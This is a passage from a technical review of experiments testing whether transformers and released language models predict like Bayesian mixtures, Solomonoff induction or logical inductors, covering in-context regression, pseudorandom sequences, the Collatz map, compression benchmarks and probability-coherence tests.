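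With up to about 64 tasks on the list, a transformer of about 1.6 million parameters behaved like the list-based predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With longer lists, it behaved more like ridge regression. From about a thousand tasks up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, extra training made the network more like the list-based predictor. Above that threshold, extra training made it more like ridge regression, even though the list-based predictor has the lower training loss. At 32,768 tasks, each task had already occurred nearly 4,000 times in the basic training run, so lack of exposure does not obviously explain this.

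The word "non-Bayesian" in the title is relative to the training distribution, since ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a broader prior. The network's predictions therefore fit a prior that covered more tasks than its training had included. This helps the Solomonoff reading, because human text cannot contain every computable source. But the broader prior was the Gaussian distribution from which the researchers had drawn the training tasks, not a universal prior. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, the network learned the best predictor for that distribution.

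Raventós and colleagues also found that weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed but made the network somewhat less accurate. Making a small transformer larger raised the number of tasks needed, presumably because a larger network can learn a longer list of tasks. Doubling the number of weights per task roughly doubled the number of tasks needed. They don't know how to apply these results to language, where it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks and count them.

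### Predicting a network's mistakes

Later experiments usually draw new parameters for every sequence, so there is no list of them to memorise. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises one such project by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers on several families of statistical model. The transformers often matched or approached full Bayesian calculations, and often stayed close when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

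Feder and Urbanke (2026) used a stricter test in *Learning Source Structure*. They calculated what the Bayesian predictor would do in unfamiliar conditions, including where it would go wrong, and checked whether transformers did the same. This predictor knows the family of sources and the prior, but not the parameters of the current sequence.

In one family, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and each value changes independently according to its own matrix of transition probabilities. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two 8 × 8 matrices, with 112 free parameters, while one that ignores it has to learn a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,032. After training a transformer on such sequences, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the token labels, so that the tokens no longer stood for the same pairs as in training. The Bayesian predictor cannot adapt, because every source in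 its prior uses the old labels. It keeps losing more bits than a predictor that knows the true source, however long the sequence, and the transformer lost almost exactly the same amount.

A second test replaced the transition matrices partway through a sequence. Replacing both should add twice as much loss as replacing one, because the Bayesian predictor treats the two values separately. A third test used a different family of sources, which vary in how strongly the next token depends on the current one. Copying what followed the same token earlier in the sequence helps when this dependence is strong and does harm when there is none. The transformers gained from copying in the same conditions as the Bayesian predictor did.

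| Test | Predicted from the Bayesian calculation | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coins: total saving over 256 tosses from knowing that the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 | 2.290 bits | 2.293 bits |
| Shuffled labels: extra loss per token after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 bits | 2.309 bits |
| Both matrices replaced: extra loss per token | 0.345 bits | 0.350 bits |
| Strong dependence: gain per token from word order after 64 tokens | 0.262 bits | 0.263 bits |

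The shuffled-label result is the strongest evidence because a method without the Bayesian predictor's assumptions would not be expected to suffer the same permanent loss, whereas many methods can predict well on familiar data. The doubling is weaker evidence because, as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats the two values separately and symmetrically would show it.

Small networks failed when the structure was harder to find. In another family, the assignment of labels to pairs changed with every sequence, so the network had to infer it from context. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token relative to a predictor given the source. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs had an excess loss of 0.124, so these transformers had gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training had an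 excess loss of about 0.040, close to the 0.038 of the predictor given the family. Feder and Urbanke changed the size, the amount of training and the schedule together, so their results do not separate the effects.

Their largest network had 26 million parameters. They also caution that equal losses do not show that a transformer computes a posterior internally, though the theorem about the Bayesian mixture does not require it to do so.

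### A consistency test on released language models

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for a language model trained on human text, but researchers can still test whether the model has properties that a Bayesian predictor must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one such property, the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin, and requires that a predictor not change its forecast, on average, by imagining data it hasn't observed.

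The woman who had seen six heads in eight tosses put the probability of another head at 68.5%. If she imagines that the next toss is a head, her probability of a head on the toss after that rises to 70.3%, and if she imagines a tail, it falls to 64.7%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these average to 68.5%. A model whose forecasts don't average out this way can change its own forecast by generating text, without receiving any information.

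Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. They gave each model 50 outcomes of a biased coin and let it generate more. Over 25 further outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common over 100 outcomes. When the data were numbers from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with invented patient records.

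They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank with more observed tosses. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain more slowly than a Bayesian predictor would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The older GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closest to Bayesian behaviour. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin test. If so, part of the failure comes from training done after next-token training.

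Long continuations may also differ from short ones simply because the model has more steps in which to drift away from the task. A model with a 1% chance of drifting at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues discuss this problem and tried to limit it by keeping most of their tests short and removing outliers.

They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. This is too strong if "Bayesian" covers any mixture over sources. The martingale test assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which is rarely true of human text. People who make up coin tosses tend to switch between heads and tails too often, and a list on a web page may end or change format. A perfect Bayesian mixture over the sources of human text would give these possibilities some weight, so it could fail the test. The result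 shows that these models, released between 2020 and 2023, did not treat a list of coin tosses as a statistician would. It doesn't show how much of the discrepancy comes from a different prior and how much from poor approximation.

### Sequences with short rules

The experiments described so far all use partly random sources. To get closer to mathematics, researchers have also trained networks on sequences that follow a deterministic rule, which an ideal predictor would soon predict without error.

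A linear congruential generator makes each number from the last by multiplying by a constant a, adding a constant c and keeping the remainder after division by a modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 0, it gives

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9,

and then repeats. The sequence looks irregular, but the numbers alternate between even and odd, and their remainders after division by 4 run 0, 3, 2, 1 over and over. In binary, the last digit has a period of 2, the last two a period of 4, and so on.

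*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers learned to predict such sequences from context, even when the values of a and c were absent from training. With a fixed modulus, they succeeded for moduli up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. They learned to factorise the modulus and to represent numbers digit by digit, which fits the periodic structure described above. They could also predict sequences with moduli not seen in training by first estimating the modulus from the context. The amount of context they needed grew more slowly than the modulus.

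Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they scramble their internal state and output only part of it. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) used generators with a 16-bit internal state and an 8-bit output. Transformers trained on one type of generator reached almost 100% accuracy once the context held 128 outputs. A single transformer trained on several types learned more slowly, since it also had to identify which type had produced the sequence.

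Those 128 outputs contain 1,024 bits. If a, c and the starting state are all unknown, a predictor has to find at most 48 bits, which six or seven outputs could in principle supply. The transformers therefore needed up to twenty times as much context as an ideal predictor with unlimited computation. Such a predictor can try every combination of a, c and starting state, but a transformer has to use regularities it can detect in one pass.

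Neither kind of generator tests the cryptographic case, where no efficient predictor should succeed. A 16-bit state has only 65,536 possible values, and linear congruential generators are easy to crack. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate linear congruential generators and the more complicated Mersenne Twister. The proof assumes that the transformer has suitable parameters and knows the state. It doesn't show that training would find those parameters or that the transformer could infer the state from the output.

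#### The Collatz map

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) uses a rule with a variable number of steps. The Collatz map halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2, so starting from 7 it gives 11, 17, 26 and 13. A "long Collatz step" applies the rule for odd numbers until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd, so it takes 7 straight to 13. Computing it requires two loops whose lengths depend on the starting number. For 7, the first loop has three steps and the second has one.

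The experiment used 56 transformers, each with a four-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder, trained on about 300 million random odd numbers below 10¹² and their successors. The transformers differed only in the base of their input and output numbers, which ranged from 2 to 57. Accuracy on new numbers reached 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

The lengths of the two loops depend on how the number ends in binary, and each transformer was almost always right on some endings and almost always wrong on the rest. The base-11 transformer, for example, was right at least 96% of the time on numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16, and less than 1% of the time on all others. Those are three of the eight possible odd remainders, or 37.5%, which accounts for its score. All the transformers learned the endings in the same order. The base-15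 and base-17 transformers were both right or both wrong in 98% of cases.

The task is easier in even bases because a number's last digits determine its binary ending. In base 16, the last digit alone gives the last four binary digits. In base 3, every digit affects the binary ending, so a transformer has to combine them all before it can compute how long to run each loop.

The choice of base would hardly affect the Solomonoff predictor, because a short program can convert one base to another. But the base-3 transformer still got three-quarters of its answers wrong after 300 million examples. Each input was a single number with no earlier examples in the context, so the shortfall was in the training run. Gradient descent evidently did not favour rules by the length of their shortest program.

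Charton and Narayanan report that in over 90% of failures, the transformer did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong loop lengths, usually the longest it had learned so far. This would make sense for a well-calibrated predictor with limited computation. Suppose a transformer can only tell whether a number ends in one, two, or at least three 1s in binary. Of the numbers that end in at least three 1s, half end in exactly three and a quarter in exactly four. The most probable answer for all of these numbers is therefore the one for three, which is correct only for those that end in exactly three.

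An accuracy below 1% is therefore compatible with sensible probabilities. If the transformer gave 50% to the answer for three 1s and 25% to the answer for four, it would have the right credences given what it had learned, yet it would never output the answer for four. Counting exact matches cannot distinguish this from unjustified confidence in the wrong answer, but measuring log loss on the unlearned endings could, because the loss on the correct answer would be 2 bits with sensible probabilities and far higher with unjustified confidence.

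### From synthetic sequences to human text

These experiments show that ordinary transformers, trained by gradient descent, can come within a few hundredths of a bit of the exact Bayesian predictor, even when the evidence is scattered across the context. It is harder to establish whether large language models do the same with human text. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that the true posterior is unknown for natural language, so a good score could come from learned heuristics or memorised templates rather than Bayesian computation.

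It is also unclear which experiment human text resembles. If each document is like a fresh draw from a stable family of sources, the results of Feder and Urbanke should carry over. If the corpus repeats a limited set of sources, the number of sources matters, as in the regression experiments. Comparing model sizes doesn't settle the question, because language models have thousands of times as many parameters as most of these networks and can learn a much longer list of tasks, but their training data are also far more varied.

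Feder and Urbanke derive predictions for language models that researchers could test without knowing the true mixture. When a text comes from outside the family of training sources, a longer prompt should not remove all the extra loss. When the source of a text changes partway through, the model should adapt slowly, because it treats the earlier text as evidence about the later text.

Such tests concern the Bayesian side of the comparison. None of the experiments above tested a network on two questions about the same mathematical fact, so none can show whether its probabilities are coherent. Researchers could do this with the Collatz data by training a network on correct answers to two opposite questions about the length of a loop, such as "Is it longer than three?" and "Is it three or less?", with different numbers chosen for each question. In a base where the network cannot work out the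 length, the Solomonoff reading predicts that its two probabilities of "yes" will follow the frequencies in the training data, while the logical-induction reading predicts that they will add up to about 1.

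## Compression measurements

Any model that predicts text can compress it, and the size of the compressed file in bits is almost exactly the model's total log loss. Researchers can therefore use file sizes to compare neural networks with ordinary compression programs, and some treat good compression as evidence that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction.

### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding turns a text into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose the text consists of the four tokens "13", "is", "prime" and a full stop, and that a model gives them the (invented) probabilities below. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. It keeps the share for "13", divides that among all possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats this for the remaining tokens.

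| Token | Probability | Interval that the encoder keeps | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1/8 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 3 bits |
| is | 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 1 bit |
| prime | 1/4 | 0.28125 to 0.296875 | 2 bits |
| . | 1/2 | 0.2890625 to 0.296875 | 1 bit |

The last interval is 1/128 wide, which is the product of the four probabilities. It contains the numbers that begin 0.0100101 in binary, so the encoder outputs the seven digits 0100101. The total log loss is also 7 bits. With less convenient probabilities, the code for the entire text is up to two bits longer than the log loss, however long the text is.

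To decode the number, the receiver runs the same model and divides the interval the same way. The number lies in the share of "13", so the first token is "13". The receiver gives that token to the model, divides that token's share, and finds that the next token is "is".

### Counting the model

The receiver needs the model to decode the message. If both sides already have it, seven bits are enough. Otherwise the sender has to transmit the model too, and a fair measurement includes its size. Without this rule, anyone could compress any file to almost nothing with a "model" that stores the file and assigns it a probability of 1.

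By dominance, the Solomonoff predictor M's total loss in bits is at most that of any computable predictor plus the length of that predictor's program. The size of a compressed file is therefore an upper bound on M's loss only if it includes the model.

Compressed size can be measured with a two-part code or an online code. A two-part code adds the size of the trained parameters to the log loss. An online code avoids sending the parameters, because the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them on each piece of the file after it is sent. The total is the size of the training program plus the network's losses during training. The two codes measure separate candidates for what might approximate Solomonoff induction, the trained network for the two-part code and the training run for the online code.

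### Text, images and audio

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, compressed a gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, small greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. They compared standard compression programs with Llama 2 and with Chinchilla, a language model of up to 70 billion parameters trained on text. The neural networks read the data in separate 2,048-byte pieces, but the figures below for the standard programs are for whole files. Each figure is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, and the last column gives the amount to add for the size of the model itself, at two bytes per parameter.

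| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Add for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | almost 0 |
| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | almost 0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | almost 0 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | almost 0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,400 |
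| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,000 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on photographs and 16.4% on speech.) Chinchilla compresses all three kinds of data better than every standard program if its parameters aren't counted. Counting them makes the compressed Wikipedia file 140 times as large as the original. Chinchilla saves about 240 megabytes per gigabyte of Wikipedia compared with gzip, so it would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of similar text to save as much space as its 140 gigabytes of parameters take up.

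Chinchilla's Wikipedia figure probably reflects some memorization, because its training data included Wikipedia. Photographs and speech are a better test of whether the model can adapt to an unfamiliar source from context. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of these files, whereas Chinchilla shrank them by half or more. Chinchilla's effective prior is evidently much broader. However, a model could save many bits on both photographs and speech just by expecting numbers to repeat or change slowly, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, as do successive moments of a sound. These results therefore don't show that Chinchilla's prior is universal.

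Smaller networks can beat standard compressors even when the compressed size includes their parameters. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained networks with millions of parameters on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images, audio or some combination of these. They then compressed a gigabyte of each type from outside the training distribution. Ten million parameters at two bytes each would take up 2% of a gigabyte. Relatively small models beat gzip and LZMA2, as well as specialised formats such as PNG and FLAC. On audio, the best result was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC.

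But these networks generally compressed a type of data poorly if it had been absent from training. A network trained on several types did well on all of them, so small size alone does not explain the failure. A Bayesian mixture over the training sources should behave the same way. A universal mixture would use at most a fixed number of bits more than any compressor designed for the unfamiliar type, however much data there was. Chinchilla's better transfer could come from its size or its more varied training text, and this comparison does not separate the two.

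#### Claims about the Solomonoff distribution

In *Understanding is Compression*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) claim that large models approximate the Solomonoff distribution. Their system, LMCompress, uses a model suited to each kind of data. For images, it uses iGPT, which predicts pixels and was trained on a vast collection of images. It compressed one set of photographs to 15% of their original size, compared with 34% for JPEG-XL. On another set it reached 22%, compared with the 48% that Delétang and colleagues reported for Chinchilla, though that comparison is loose because Chinchilla was given greyscale patches. For audio and specialised texts, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on data of the same kind. The compressed sizes do not include the models themselves.

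These results fit the theorem about training better than they fit the claim. Li and colleagues cite the theorem that a fully trained network converges on the Bayes-optimal predictor, and treat it as a way around the Solomonoff predictor being uncomputable. But the Bayes-optimal predictor in that theorem is the mixture over the training sources. Their gains came from models trained on the right kind of data, as one would expect if the network learns that mixture.

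They also write that their results go far past "the Shannon entropy bound". No lossless code can do this on average, because a source's entropy is the lowest expected code length any method can achieve. Zenil and colleagues make the same objection. Beating JPEG-XL by a factor of two shows that JPEG-XL was far above the bound.

#### The record with everything counted

A long-running public contest also uses the first gigabyte of English Wikipedia, and counts the program's size toward the total. According to Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, gzip reduces the file to about 323 megabytes, and as of September 2026 the best entry reduces it to about 97. That entry is one of a family of programs that combine many neural networks to predict each bit. Another leading entry, NNCP, trains its network on the file while compressing it, which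 makes it an online code.

So the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 776 million bits, and M's loss on the file would be no more than that. The record is only slightly larger than Chinchilla's 83 megabytes, which excludes the model's 140 gigabytes of parameters. The record is therefore better evidence that neural networks find short descriptions, although the programs that set it are purpose-built compressors, not language models trained in the usual way.

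### Mathematical text

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that compress mathematics well are also good at solving problems. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress 101 million characters of recent mathematics papers. Bits per token would have been misleading because models split text into tokens of different sizes. Bits per character is the loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character, as *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) explains for computer code.

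They compared these figures with scores on four sets of problems, ranging from school word problems to competition mathematics. Across the models, the correlation was about −0.95, so fewer bits per character went with higher scores in a nearly straight line. Correlations were similar for coding and general knowledge. The whole study covered 31 public models, tested where possible before any training to follow instructions.

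The mathematics figure leaves out the three Qwen models, which scored higher than their compression would predict. Huang and colleagues checked how much probability each model gave to the least likely tokens in the test problems. The Qwen models gave these tokens unusually high probabilities, which suggests that their training data included some of the problems.

Mathematics scores correlated much more weakly with compression of ordinary web text than with compression of papers. Exposure to mathematics could therefore explain a good part of the correlation with papers, because a model trained on more mathematics will both predict papers better and solve more problems. That correlation doesn't show that one ability produces the other, or what kind of probabilities a model assigns to mathematical claims.

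Most of the bits in a paper encode wording, notation and the choice of what to write next. In the earlier example of "7 × 8 = 56", only 2 of the 12 bits depended on multiplication. A model could save thousands of bits on a paper's prose and get a good compression score even if it couldn't predict whether the paper's main theorem was true.

### Writing a short program

A language model can also compress data by writing a program that prints it. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 74 bytes, or 592 bits, of data. The data contain runs that rise by a constant amount, such as 110, 113, 116, …, and one passage that occurs twice. Gzip makes the data longer, a language model with arithmetic coding compresses them to 416 bits, and a short program that prints them takes 320 bits.

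The language model loses most where a pattern ends. It gives one of the later numbers in the rising sequence a probability of 25%, at a cost of 2 bits, but it then gives the first number of the next stretch only 0.05%, at a cost of 11 bits. When the repeated passage appears, the model recognises it and spends just 0.04 bits on the last number. The program spends about 20 to 25 bits on each regular stretch, whatever its length. (The comparison favours the program a little, because the researchers wrote its language for sequences of this type. It also favours the language model, whose parameters do not count.)

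In the test, models had to write the shortest Python program that would print a given sequence. The natural sequences were pieces of audio, text and DNA, usually 128 bytes long, and the synthetic ones came from random programs built from simple operations. Llama 3.1 405B wrote programs with the wrong output for 78% of the natural sequences and 66% of the synthetic ones. GPT-4o failed on 40% of the natural sequences and on either 45% or 55% of the synthetic ones, since the paper gives both figures. These models date from 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

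A program that prints the sequence unchanged counts as correct, so even a low failure rate wouldn't have meant good compression. Yoran and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a million synthetic sequences paired with programs. It did much better than the larger models on new synthetic sequences but still did badly on real data.

Failure on this test does not refute the Solomonoff reading, because a Bayesian mixture can predict well without being able to output its best hypothesis. In the 74-byte example, which bears on that reading more directly, encoding the data with the model's own predictions takes 96 more bits than a program that prints the data. For one short sequence, though, the choice of programming language could account for a gap of that size.

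#### An objective that rewards short descriptions

Log loss does not explicitly reward short programs, so researchers have tried adding a term that does. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2026) define objectives that add the length of a transformer's description to the length of the data when encoded with it. They prove that for some of these objectives, the transformer with the lowest total compresses any dataset to within a fixed number of bits of the best possible length, as the limits on its size and computation grow. They also construct a version that gradient descent can optimise.

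On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers did not find it when they started from random parameters.

Musat's argument from weight decay applies only at the global optimum. Shaw and colleagues found that training can miss a global optimum even when the objective was designed to favour short descriptions, which weakens the argument. But they tested only one task, so their experiment cannot show that the same happens in large-scale training on text.

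### Low loss and the weighting of programs

Zenil and colleagues argue that compression is too weak a test of Solomonoff induction. LZW, a standard compression algorithm, shortens a file by finding repeated strings. It shortens regular data more than irregular data, but it doesn't compare the programs that might have generated the data. A network trained on log loss might do the same with subtler statistics. Every Solomonoff predictor compresses well, but so does a good statistical model that gives no extra weight to short programs.

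One proposal is to compare sequences in which a statistical method detects equal regularity but whose generating programs differ in length. For example, gzip can compress the digits of the square root of an arbitrary large number no better than random digits, although a short program prints them.

The best reply is that the Solomonoff reading is about a model's predictions, not its internal procedure. A network whose loss stayed within a few bits of M's on every kind of sequence would approximate M, however it worked inside. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn such a procedure, and deny only that low log loss guarantees that it has.

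Nobody can measure how far a compressor is from M. A better compressor gives a tighter upper bound on M's loss, but M's actual loss may be far below it. On the million-bit pseudorandom string from the earlier example, every efficient compressor would need close to a million bits, while M's loss would be at most about 1,128 bits. In a later version of their argument, as Zenil and colleagues summarise it, Wan and Mei assume the point in dispute, which is that their computable lower bound is close to M.

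#### Tests with a mixture that can be calculated

Zenil and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a small set of programs. In one experiment, they gave several predictors the first 16 bits of 48 sequences and had them predict the next 64. Context tree weighting, which gives exact Bayesian predictions for Markov sources, had a lower log loss than a small transformer (0.81 compared with 6.89 per bit), but both predicted only about 54% of the later bits correctly, little better than chance. A mixture over explicit programs, weighted towards short ones, predicted 65% correctly.

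Better compression therefore did not lead to better extrapolation. But the transformer had trained only on the 16 bits it was given, so it is a poor stand-in for a language model. A mixture that weighted every matching program equally got 75%, so the experiment does not show that favouring short programs helps.

They also tested 26 released language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The comparison was with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far and ignores all other patterns. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 1/10 can never lose more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, beyond what the code loses. On its worst sequence of 24 digits, the best language model lost 4.5 bits more than the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst model 128. (Guessing uniformly would lose 38 bits in total.)

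The weight of 1/10 is arbitrary, so these figures are less damaging than they look. If the shortest program for the code were 100 bits long, M's own loss could exceed the code's by up to about 100 bits without violating dominance. Whether the excess stops growing matters more. Over 256 digits, it levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, as it would for a Bayesian mixture, but kept increasing for three other models.

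Even this difference is uncertain. The researchers used only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them to add up to 1, which discarded up to 83% of the probability for one model. The three models whose losses levelled off also gave the most probability to other tokens. Zenil and colleagues found no clear effect of model size or later training on how closely a model followed the program-weighted mixture.

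A further test checked whether the models' predictions could be a mixture, with any weights, over the 177,591 programs in the set. It ruled this out in 80 of 91 cases, because the models gave some probability to sequences that none of those programs prints. The Solomonoff predictor would fail this test too, since its mixture also includes every other computable source.

### Whether compression can separate the two readings

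A logical inductor given mathematical text as data would also compress it well, because it too is a universal predictor in the limit. A low number of bits per character is therefore compatible with both readings.

Where the two readings differ, the best text predictor produces the smallest total file by definition, even if its probabilities are incoherent. In the earlier example, it answers "Yes" to "Is N prime?" with a probability of 47% and to "Is N composite?" with a probability of 92%. One way to make these coherent is to average the two implied probabilities that N is prime, 47% and 8%, which gives 27.5% for "prime" and 72.5% for "composite". On the text that people actually wrote, this would add 0.12 bits for each question of the first kind and 0.17 for each of the second.

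The extra bits would be too few to notice in a measurement of a whole corpus. Huang and colleagues used 101 million characters of mathematics, which would take 67 million bits at the rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, about 0.66 bits per character. A thousand pairs of these questions would add about 300 bits, or one part in 225,000.

Log loss becomes informative if researchers choose the numbers themselves and measure the loss only on the answers. Suppose they draw random numbers near 10²⁰, keep those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and score the probability the model gives that each is prime. A model that cannot test primality and has learned writers' preference for primes would still answer 47%. Its log loss would average about 0.52 bits more per question than that of a model that gave the mathematically justified 8.1%, a difference that would be clear after a hundred questions.

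## Tests of released models: consistency across related mathematical statements

Coherence is the main remaining difference between the two readings, and it matters most on questions a model cannot answer. Researchers have tested many released language models for coherence, usually by asking related questions in separate sessions. But most of the questions concern elections, share prices or everyday facts, and tests in logic or mathematics mostly record yes-or-no answers instead of credences. The evidence about mathematical statements is therefore partly indirect.

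### Reading a credence from a model

The most direct method is to ask a question such as "Is 1,003 prime?" and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The result depends on the wording, and developers of many leading models do not release these probabilities. The method also fails if the model generates reasoning before its answer. A model that has written "1,003 = 17 × 59" will assign "No" a probability near 100%, even if it would have assigned 50% without the calculation.

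Experimenters can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses agreement among repeated answers as a proxy for the correctness of a mathematical statement. But more samples only give a better estimate of how often the model makes the statement. If it makes the same mistake 95% of the time, the estimate approaches 95%. Small samples can also make a coherent model look incoherent. If a model answers "Yes" half the time both to a question and to its negation, the two percentages should add up to 100%. But if an experimenter asks each question 20 times, chance alone will typically move the total by about 16 points.

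Many recent tests ask the model for a probability. This works with any model, but the number is generated text and need not match how often the model would answer "Yes". The probability may also be of something other than a statement's truth. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) studied the probabilities ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave of its resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which can be very low even for a conjecture that is almost certainly true.

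*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model's numbers are incoherent, either its beliefs are incoherent or the method does not report them faithfully. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, suggest how the reporting could go wrong. They found that the models' judgments broke the laws of probability systematically, much as people's do, and compare this with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. In the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines a few cases, finds the fraction in which the event happens, and moves that fraction towards one half because the sample is small.

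Suppose a person gives a credence of 1/3 to each possible remainder when some huge number is divided by 3. If, for each remainder, she imagines four cases and then adds one success and one failure as the correction, she will report 39% on average, and the three reports will total about 117% on average. Her reports are then incoherent even though her credences are coherent. Her reports for a statement and its negation would still add up to 100% on average, so this mechanism cannot explain persistent failures on negation.

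Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, applied several established methods to claims without a settled truth value and concluded that the models of the time lacked coherent probabilistic beliefs. Using several methods makes it less likely that a fault in one of them is mistaken for a fault in the model. But *Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether the notion of a credence makes sense for a language model at all.

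Coherent answers would not settle the matter either. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires coherence for attributing beliefs to a model, but notes that other things, such as truth in some imagined world, are also coherent. A model that predicted what one consistent author would write would pass every coherence test, even if that author were wrong.

### Profit as a measure of incoherence

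*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee. The model's probabilities serve as the opening prices of an automated market maker. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to q earns ln(q/p) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss.

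Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 50% and its negation 60%. The trader moves the prices to 44.95% and 55.05%, which add up to 100%. If the statement is true, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the statement and gains 11.7 cents on the negation. If it is false, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the statement and loses 8.6 cents on the negation. Either way, the profit is about 1 cent. Paleka and colleagues count any guaranteed profit of at least 1 cent as a failure.

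The best text predictor in the earlier primality example would fail this test badly, because a trader could make about 23 cents from its answers of 47% and 92%.

The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 89% and 1% miss a total of 100% by ten points, as do 50% and 60%, but the trader makes more from the first pair, 5.7 cents. This suits mathematics, where a coherent reasoner should be nearly certain of many statements.

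This trader exploits the same kind of mistake as the traders in logical induction, but it bets only once, and the experimenter tells it how the statements are related. A logical inductor's guarantee applies only in the long run, so no finite number of failures can prove that a model isn't a logical inductor. Still, failures on something as simple as negation are strong evidence against comparing the model to one.

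Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models, on ten rules of probability, using questions from prediction markets. The table gives the failure rates of o1-mini, one of the reasoning models, on five of the rules.

| Rule | What coherence requires | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 56% |
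| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable as P | 27% |
| Conjunction | "P and Q" is no more probable than P or Q alone, and at least as probable as their sum minus 1 | 24% |
| Conditional | P's probability times Q's probability given P equals that of "P and Q" | 41% |

The consequence and conjunction rules set only upper or lower limits, so rough answers often satisfy them by luck. The lower rates for these two rules therefore do not show that o1-mini handled them better.

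One would expect these failures from a text predictor. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues more generally that any consistency in a model's answers to logically equivalent questions comes from regularities in its training data, and that the training objective does not guarantee it.

Noise could explain much of the result, though. If each answer varied randomly around a coherent value near 50%, with a standard deviation of ten points, about 48% of negation pairs would fail. The questions are also about future events rather than theorems, so the uncertainty about them is empirical, and the test measures only whether a model's answers fit the logical relations between the questions.

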